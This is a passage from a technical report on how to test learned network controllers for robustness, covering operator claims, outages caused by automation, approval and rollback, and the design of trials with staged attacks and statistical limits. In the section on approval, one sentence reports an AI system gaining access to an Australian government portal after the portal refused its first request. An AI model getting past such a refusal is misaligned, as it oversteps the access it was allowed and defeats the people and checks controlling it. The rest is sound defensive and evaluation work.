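Suppose users report 100 problems and an automatic system fixes 20 of them. The system also opens 200 tickets for brief glitches that would have cleared up by themselves, and closes them a minute later. It has then addressed 220 of 300 tickets, or 73%, although 80 of the 100 problems that users reported remain. Nothing suggests that HPE's figure arose this way, but the percentage of tickets addressed is not enough to rule it out.

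A ticket count also gives a disconnected printer the same weight as a hospital network outage. A repair that makes something else worse may appear as one closed ticket and, later, a new one that seems unrelated.

Some operators report results that are closer to what customers experience, which makes them better measures than tickets. Fierce Network reports 12.6% less lost wireless traffic and 6% faster repairs in Telkomsel's test of predictive AI in eastern Indonesia. China Mobile cites repair times about 30% shorter in operations centres that reached Level 4. However, the article gives no results from comparable regions or centres over the same period, so milder weather or new equipment could have produced some of the improvement.

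During a winter storm in the United States in January 2026, more than a million customers lost power, and T-Mobile's autonomous network adjusted its antennas around 30,000 times to keep people connected, according to the company's technology chief. The storm was a large, unplanned change in conditions of the kind that simulations struggle to reproduce. However, the number of adjustments does not show whether they improved coverage, and the technology chief did not compare the result with fixed antennas or a simple rule.

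Rerouting around failures, the task closest to the traffic engineering experiments, is also available as a commercial service. Tata Communications offers one that reroutes traffic between data centres within seconds of a disruption, according to Computer Weekly. The article calls the routing "deterministic", so a learned model may not choose the paths, and fast rerouting is not in itself evidence about learned controllers.

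None of these figures separates attacks from ordinary faults. If a compromised switch under-reports its load, as in the experiments of Burke and colleagues, and the system sends it more traffic, the operator might not open a ticket. Such an attack would appear in an operator's statistics only if it caused visible damage and somebody traced that damage to the false reports.

### Outages caused by automation

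Automation has caused or widened several large outages, although the known causes were in conventional software. For example, in the cloud outage that Krentsel and colleagues reconstructed, the controller acted on an incomplete map of the network.

In October 2021, an engineer doing routine maintenance at Facebook issued a command that disconnected the company's data centres from each other. A program that should have blocked the command had a bug. Automation then made the outage worse. Facebook's name servers, which give other computers the addresses of its services, were programmed to withdraw from the internet if they could not reach the data centres. This rule was sensible for a single faulty server, but all the servers withdrew at once, and Facebook's services were unavailable for about six hours.

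In October 2025, two automatic processes at Amazon's cloud business interfered with each other and deleted the address record of a major database service. The automation could not repair the record, so staff restored it by hand.

A learned controller could fail by acting on a faulty map, responding the same way everywhere at once, or conflicting with another automatic system. Most of the experiments test one controller on its own, so they would miss the last two kinds of failure.

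None of these three accounts involves a learned model, but that is only weak evidence that learning is safe. Learned systems still make a small share of the decisions in most networks. Large cloud outages become public because millions of people notice them, but a company that sells or promotes a learned system has little reason to publish its smaller failures.

### Approval and rollback

Operators can fairly reply that people make mistakes too, as the command at Facebook shows. A learned controller is an improvement if it causes less damage than the staff and software it replaces. Making that comparison requires error rates for both, but the operators' reports include neither.

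They also reply that people still supervise these systems. Telecoms Tech News reports that none of the 50 operators in a sample followed by the research firm TeckNexus had removed human reviewers from exception handling. NVIDIA's *How Telcos Build Autonomous Networks with Agentic AI* recommends that, in riskier parts of a network, operators review an agent's proposed changes before it makes them in production.

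Human approval works best for rare and important changes. Reviewing each of T-Mobile's 30,000 antenna adjustments for one minute would have taken 500 hours. For emergencies, people can realistically only approve types of action and their limits in advance, as HPE's customers do. Those limits need to be enforced outside the model. TelecomTV mentions a recent case in which an AI system gained access to an Australian government portal after the portal refused its first request.

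Rollback, which restores the previous configuration when a change goes badly, is quick and needs no reviewer. It is a good remedy for ordinary mistakes, but it assumes that measurements reveal the mistake and that the old configuration still suits the network. If a compromised switch attracts traffic and reports normal performance, nothing triggers the rollback. If a controller moves traffic from link A to link B and link A then fails, a rollback in response to congestion on link B would send the traffic back to the failed link.

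Records help after an incident if they are detailed enough. Lupo argues that ordinary logs may not be, because operators must be able to reconstruct which agent acted, on what information and with whose permission. TM Forum now offers a certification for such controls. The winning team at a TM Forum hackathon built a system that stopped autonomous operations when they exceeded set limits and asked a person to decide, though it ran in a simulated network.

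### Sensors in use

Among the sensor-network studies, the two-week deployment of light-powered sensors by Fraternali and colleagues is closer to everyday use than the simulated hospital ward or the hour-long testbed runs. But those sensors did not forward one another's packets, so an attacker who controlled one could not have diverted its neighbours' traffic to it.

The methods operators use to supervise learned systems are also harder to apply to sensors. Sending detailed logs uses up energy on a battery-powered node that sleeps most of the time, and a command to restore the node's old settings has to reach it by radio. If a bad routing decision has cut the node off, the command may not arrive until somebody visits the site.

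## What a trial in a real network would need to show

A trial can show how a learned controller compares with the alternatives and how it copes with attacks, but only if the operator decides before collecting any data which claim to test and which alternatives and disturbances to include. An operator who chooses the measure afterwards can easily pick the one on which the learned controller did best.

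### The claim and the comparison

The claim that a controller is robust is too vague to test. A trial could test a more specific claim, for example that in more than 98% of single-link failures in the western region, the controller takes no more than ten minutes to restore all the traffic the remaining links can carry.

The trial has to run the existing controller under the same conditions as the learned one, because the operator would keep the existing controller if the learned one were not adopted. It should also run a good hand-written rule, because a new controller can beat an old one for reasons unrelated to learning, as Dimmer partly did on D-Cube. All three controllers should get the same measurements, tunnels and runtime guard. If only the learned controller has a guard, nobody can tell whether an improvement came from the controller or the guard.

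An optimizer can later calculate the best achievable result for each interval, so the operator can report regret as well as raw performance. The optimizer needs the true topology and traffic from records the simulated attacker could not alter.

Much of this comparison can start with replayed traffic. *REPETITA* (2017) provides network topologies, standard algorithms and a fixed set of analyses so that other researchers can repeat traffic-engineering tests. An operator that cannot publish its own topology could at least publish the controller's results on these shared topologies.

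### The disturbances

| Disturbance | How to produce it | Why to include it |
|---|---|---|
| Link loss | Shut down a link without warning the controller | Rerouting is the controller's basic task in a failure |
| Partial capacity loss | Switch off some of the circuits in a link | It is common, and rules that react only to dead links miss it |
| Nodes joining and leaving | Add a router or sensor, and switch off another | The controller has to handle a network of a new size and shape |
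| Mixed hardware | Use old and new devices on the same routes | Slow or weak devices can delay reports and new rules |
| False reports | Alter the reports from a stated share of nodes | The damage depends on how many nodes lie, and which ones |
| Forged links | Add a link to the controller's map | A controller that adapts well will also adapt to a false map |
| Combinations | Falsify reports during a real failure | Some defences work only while the rest of the network is normal |

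A description of an attack needs to include which nodes are dishonest as well as their share of the network. In a network of 40 switches, 5% is two switches, and the two busiest may carry far more traffic than two chosen at random. The operator should test both cases.

The safest way to simulate an attack on a live network is to alter reports on their way to the controller. The controller then receives the same false data that a compromised switch would send, and the operator can stop the test at once. Attacks that drop or divert real packets should be limited to a testbed or to test traffic that no customer depends on.

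A planned shutdown can also be too easy a test. Controllers often read lists of equipment under maintenance, so they remove a listed link from their map of the network before it goes down. The operator's staff should know about the test, but the software should get no advance notice.

A trial would need to test defences together because they can interfere with one another. For example, ChameleonDisc's checks for forged links can leave a failed link on the controller's map for several seconds.

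### An attacker who knows the defence

The team that plays the attacker should get the model, the guard's rules, all alarm thresholds and the fallback procedure, because the experiments of Han and colleagues suggest that secrecy is a poor defence.

The team also needs limits, such as control of two switches and 1,000 attempts on a testbed, because otherwise it could switch everything off. It should have the same limits and the same time against the learned controller, the existing controller and the hand-written rule, or the learned controller will look worse just because the team tried harder against it.

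Some false inputs are easy to reject. Hè and colleagues note that a standard attack on neural networks can pair a delivery rate that implies a full link with heavy packet loss on an uncongested one, a combination no real queue could cause. A consistency check would catch this, so an informed attacker would send reports that agree with each other. The team should test both kinds of false report, because the difference in damage shows how much the check helps.

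The operator should record the worst damage found after 100, 300 and 1,000 attack attempts. If the damage is still rising at the end, the search was too short. After every repair, the testing team should start the search again with full knowledge of the repair.

### What to measure

- Delivery is the share of packets that arrive. The operator should also report it as a share of what the damaged network could have delivered.
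- Tail delay is the delay that only the slowest packets exceed, for example the slowest 1%. If 98% of packets take 10 milliseconds and 2% take 500, the average is about 20 milliseconds, but the 99th percentile is 500.
- The measure of strain is the MLU in an SDN. In a sensor network, it is the energy use of the node that drains fastest, because its failure can cut off others.
- Time to recover runs from the start of the disturbance until performance is back near the best then achievable and stays there. Otherwise, a controller that swings between good and bad routes would count as recovered at its first good one.
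- Spread is the share of traffic that gets worse service although its own links and nodes were untouched. Two controllers can lose the same number of packets, one on a single route and the other across the whole network.
- Guard activity is the share of decisions that the runtime guard changes. If the guard overrides 30% of decisions, the trial is largely a test of the guard.

Each run also has to last long enough for performance to level off. In *Designing Replicable Networking Experiments With Triscale*, Jacob, Zimmerling and colleagues (2021) tested a congestion controller whose throughput took 38 seconds to reach about 92 megabits per second. A 30-second run would have given an average throughput of about 40 megabits per second.

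### How many trials without a failure

Suppose a controller gets through n independent trials without a serious failure. If its true failure rate is r, the chance of this is (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one for which

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives r ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons who report operations without complications. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the exact limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For a limit of 1 in 10,000, the exact formula requires 29,956 trials, so the rule's 30,000 is good enough.

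If each trial is a five-minute control interval, 30,000 of them take 104 days. A single failure during that time raises the required number of intervals to about 47,000. The controller also has to be much better than the claim to pass reliably. A controller that fails once in 20,000 intervals meets the claim but has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 without a failure. At one failure in 100,000, the chance is 74%.

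This arithmetic assumes that the trials are independent, but neighbouring intervals share the same traffic, weather and faulty equipment. A common correction comes from trials that assign whole groups, such as school classes, to a treatment. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the factor by which the sample has to grow as

1 + ρ (m − 1)

where m is the number of measurements in each group and ρ is the correlation between them. Here a group is one day, with 288 intervals. The correction is only approximate for rare failures, but it shows how much evidence can disappear:

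| Correlation within a day | Effective number of trials in 104 days | 95% limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01 | About 7,750 | 1 in 2,600 |
| 0.1 | About 1,010 | 1 in 340 |
| 1 | 104 | 1 in 35 |

If the correlation between failures is 0.1, a trial would need more than eight years to establish a limit of 1 in 10,000. The operator cannot estimate that correlation from a trial with no failures, so it has to use the correlation in something it can measure, such as delay, and show how the limit changes with other values.

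Confidence intervals for averages also need to account for related measurements. *Passive Reconnaissance of Routing-Layer Defenses in OLSR-Based MANETs using ML* (2026) calculated its intervals by resampling whole simulation runs, because each run produced four related measurements that had to be kept together.

Claims about typical bad performance need far fewer runs. Jacob and colleagues calculate that, with 95% confidence, the worst of 59 independent runs is at least as bad as the 95th percentile of all runs. The same guarantee for the 99th percentile requires 299 runs. *The Time-Triggered Wireless Architecture* (2020) applied this method to a low-power radio network, with 60 runs per setting at random times over a week.

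The length of a trial can change its result. Jacob and colleagues tested a radio protocol on an office testbed, using 24 runs spread over one day for each setting. Sending each packet an extra time appeared to lower the share received from 88% to 84%. When they spread the runs over a week, the extra transmission raised the share from 80% to 88%, as expected. The building has less interference at weekends, so the first comparison partly reflected the day each setting was tested.

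These limits do not apply to an attacker who chooses when to act. Suppose a forged link does harm only if it appears within 4.5 seconds of a real failure, and the network has ten failures a year. A link forged at a random time has about a 1 in 700,000 chance of doing so. Even 30,000 random trials would have a 96% chance of missing the weakness, but an attacker who waits for a failure could exploit it on the first attempt. The results of the random trials and those of the attacking team therefore need to be reported separately, not combined into a single failure rate.

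### Why A/B tests mislead on shared links

An A/B test randomly assigns some users or traffic to a new system (B) and the rest to the old one (A). This worked for Puffer's video controllers, but routing controllers share links, so each group affects the other's results.

Suppose 12 units of traffic can use two routes, each with a capacity of 10. The old controller sends it all by the first route, loading that route to 120% of capacity. The new one uses whichever route has more room. In an A/B test with half the traffic each, the old controller puts 6 units on the first route and the new one puts its 6 on the second, so both routes run at 60%. The two controllers appear equally good because the old controller's traffic benefits just as much from the new one removing the overload.

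A trial can also make the opposite error, showing a gain that disappears when everyone adopts the change. In *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks*, Spang, Hannan and colleagues (2021) had ten applications share a link and gave some of them two connections instead of one. Applications with two connections got twice the throughput of those with one, however many had two. When all ten had two, each got the same throughput as when all had one, and the share of data that had to be resent tripled.

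Spang and colleagues found the same problem when they tested a cap on video data rates on Netflix's network. They capped 95% of the traffic on one of two similar, regularly congested links between Netflix and an internet provider, and 5% on the other. Within each link, capped traffic had 5% lower throughput than uncapped traffic, so an ordinary A/B test on either link would suggest that the cap lowered throughput. But capped traffic on the mostly capped link had 12% higher throughput than uncapped traffic on the mostly uncapped link. The cap had reduced congestion for all traffic on the mostly capped link, and the throughput of uncapped traffic there rose by 16%.

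Few operators can copy this design. Netflix had thousands of such links, and only two were suitable.

### Alternating controllers over time

A switchback test gives the whole region to one controller at a time, so the controllers never share it. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) describes the usual form, in which the experimenter divides time into blocks and randomly assigns a treatment, here a controller, to each block. Assigning controllers at random prevents a regular pattern, such as quiet weekends, from always favouring the same one.

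Spang and colleagues used their Netflix data to imitate a switchback test with one-day blocks, and the results agreed well with the comparison between the two links. A simple before-and-after comparison was biased for throughput and two other measures, probably because the whole weekend fell in one of the two periods. Spang and colleagues also recommend a trial run with the same system in every block, because any difference measured in that run is a fault in the test.

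Switchback tests are prone to carryover, because each controller takes over a network that still contains the queues and routes left by the previous one. Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, analysed systems in which such effects fade exponentially. In an ordinary switchback test, halving the error can then take eight times as much data, rather than the four times needed without carryover. Discarding the data from the start of each block, just after the switch, removes most of this extra requirement. If the effect shrinks to 37% of its size every ten minutes, 5% is left after half an hour. Discarding that half hour loses half of a one-hour block but only 2% of a one-day block.

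But longer blocks mean fewer independent comparisons. Liu and Zhong (2026), in *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments*, give the example of 20,000 ride requests in 20 blocks, which provide only 20 independent assignments. They also propose a way to find a minimum duration for carryover, by testing longer and longer durations until the test no longer detects an effect. With few blocks, the test can easily miss a weak effect that lasts longer.

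Several regions can run switchback tests at once, with some using the new controller while others use the old. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) combines this kind of balanced schedule with protection against carryover, which gives more precise results from the same period. For routing, the regions must share little traffic, or the groups will again interfere with each other.

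Some effects do not fade. A battery drained under one controller is still drained when the next takes over, and a poisoned Q-table can stay poisoned. The operator can restore the learned controller from a clean copy before each block, but then the test cannot show how damage builds up over months, which requires a long run in a separate network.

A trial's result also holds only for the period of the test. Hu and Wager note that an experiment in December measures the effect for that December, with its weather and holidays, and that applying the result to July requires further assumptions.

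A compromised switch may recognize the learned controller by the rules it sends, and behave normally until the trial is over. Bojinov and colleagues do not face this problem with ride-hailing customers. They can assume that future treatments do not affect present behaviour, because passengers do not know the next hour's price. Because an attacker may wait, a trial without attacks is no evidence that the controller is safe from them, so the operator has to stage the attacks itself.

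### Staged release

A new controller should gain control in steps, and only after it has passed the replay and testbed tests:

1. It observes without acting. The controller receives live measurements and records its decisions, while the existing controller runs the network. This reveals late answers, invalid routes and decisions that the guard would have blocked.
2. It controls a small region that has its own links, with staff on duty and the old controller ready to take over. The switchback test and the milder disturbances take place here.
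3. It takes over further regions one at a time, with a pause of at least a week after each so that every step includes a weekend.

Observation alone is not enough, because the controller's decisions don't affect the network. If the controller chooses a new route, the next measurements still come from a network where traffic follows the old one. Observation might have revealed the closed links that made one of Wang and colleagues' routing agents fail on software switches, but not how much traffic the network would lose because of them.

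If the operator increases the new controller's share of traffic in steps within one region, the controller's apparent benefit can be measured at each step. Spang and colleagues suggest comparing the benefit at different shares, for example 5%, 25% and 50%. A benefit that changes with the share is a sign that the two groups of traffic are affecting each other. *Just Ramp-up* (2024) combines data from such steps to reduce the resulting bias, but adding more steps does not always reduce it further, and one larger step is often more useful.

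Gradual release can also lead an operator to reject a good controller. Spang and colleagues tested pacing, which spaces out a sender's packets. In every test that mixed paced and unpaced traffic, the paced traffic had half the throughput of the unpaced traffic. Yet when all traffic was paced, throughput was unchanged and far fewer packets had to be resent. An operator who stopped at the first bad result would have missed this benefit. A switchback test in an isolated region is a safer way to check for such a benefit than continuing the rollout across the whole network.

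Automatic fallback returns control to the old system when a measurement crosses a set limit. The software that triggers it should run outside the model and use measurements from devices the suspected nodes do not control. It should also hand over to a controller that computes routes for the current topology, since old routes may include a link that has since failed.

The operator should deliberately trigger the fallback to the old controller during the trial, including during a link failure. If all regions fall back at once, the shift in traffic could cause new congestion, so each region should wait a slightly different length of time before switching. An attacker may also want to trigger the fallback, to force the network onto a controller that is easier to exploit, so the trial must measure how well the old controller performs under the same attack.

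Somebody has to decide when each stage is complete. TM Forum's new certification covers policy, people, process and platform controls, according to TelecomTV, and operators have to show evidence that these controls work. Written limits for each stage and records of who approved the next one would be useful evidence of this kind, but they do not replace the measured results.

### An SDN example

Suppose an operator wants to test a GNN-based controller in a region of 20 routers with few links to the rest of the network. The existing controller runs an optimizer every five minutes. The hand-written rule splits traffic between tunnels in proportion to their free capacity.

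After four weeks of observation, the operator runs one of the three controllers each day for 12 weeks. In each three-week period, every controller runs once on each day of the week, in random order. Each controller therefore runs for 28 days, and the operator discards the first half hour of data from each day.

If average maximum link utilization (MLU) varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between two controllers is about ±3 points, so a real improvement of 2 points could go unnoticed. Much of that variation comes from differences in daily traffic, which also change the optimal MLU. If daily regret, the gap between a controller's MLU and the optimum, has a standard deviation of only 1.5 points, comparing regret narrows the interval to about ±0.8 points without any extra days.

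The operator also causes eight link failures or capacity losses a day at random times, but only when the remaining links can carry the traffic. Each controller therefore faces 224 of these events. If the learned controller recovers from all of them within ten minutes, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 1.3%. A correlation of 0.1 between events on the same day raises the limit to 2.3%, slightly too high to support a claim of less than 2%. Establishing a limit of 1 in 10,000 would take over ten years at this rate. Replay can cover 30,000 combinations of failure and traffic much sooner, including the busiest hours, but it doesn't capture how live senders react.

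The attacking team tests the controller separately, on a copy of the region with generated traffic. Suppose a failure leaves two routes, each with a capacity of 10 units, and the team can double the reported capacity of the second. A runtime guard intervenes when its own counters show a link above 90% utilization. The controller splits traffic in proportion to reported capacity, so with 14 units it sends 4.7 by the first route and 9.3 by the second, and the guard acts. With 13 units, the second route gets 8.7 and reaches 87% utilization. The guard does nothing, although an even split would have kept both routes at 65%. A team that knows the threshold will wait until demand is 13 units. The operator could respond by checking reported capacities against its equipment records, and the team would then look for a way around that check.

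### A sensor-network example

Suppose a grower has 18 greenhouses, each with its own network of 20 battery-powered sensors. The grower wants to compare standard RPL, RPL with a hand-written penalty for suspicious neighbours, and a learned protocol that uses trust scores. Alternating protocols within a greenhouse would mix up their effects on the batteries, so the grower randomly assigns each protocol to six greenhouses for ten weeks. Neighbouring greenhouses use separate radio channels to limit interference.

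The trial would need to show that at least 95% of each honest node's packets arrive as long as that node still has a working route through honest nodes, even if two of the 20 nodes are dishonest. Each node numbers its packets and keeps a count in memory, and staff collect the counts at the end. Sending the counts by radio would use energy and let dishonest relays drop them.

Each greenhouse contains two models of sensor. Once a week, staff remove the battery from a relay, and they add a new node the next day. They also start one attack at a random time each week, using two nodes with altered software. In some of these attacks, they remove an unaltered relay just as the altered node next to it starts to drop packets, because a trust score is of little use to a node that has no other relay to send through.

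The attackers know the trust threshold. If the protocol stops trusting a relay that loses more than 7.7% of packets, as in iTRPL's formula, an attacker can drop 7% indefinitely. A node that depends on this relay then delivers at most 93% of its packets, which breaks the claim without raising an alarm.

Ten attacks in each of six greenhouses give 60 runs per protocol. If the runs were independent and none failed, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate would be about 5%. But runs in the same greenhouse share a layout and devices, so their outcomes may be correlated. With a correlation of 0.2, the 60 runs give about as much information as 21 independent runs, and the limit rises to 13%. Adding greenhouses would lower the limit more than running the trial for more weeks in the same six.

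Ten weeks is also short for measuring battery life. A relay that draws 1.3 milliwatts empties an 8-watt-hour battery in about 256 days, so the trial covers roughly a quarter of that time. Staff should measure the power draw of the busiest relays directly and repeat the test in another season, when larger plants may block more of the signal.

A command from the root may not reach a node with a bad route, so each node could return to standard RPL by itself after missing several consecutive messages from the root. A jammer could block those messages to switch off the learned protocol across a whole greenhouse, so one of the weekly attacks should attempt this.
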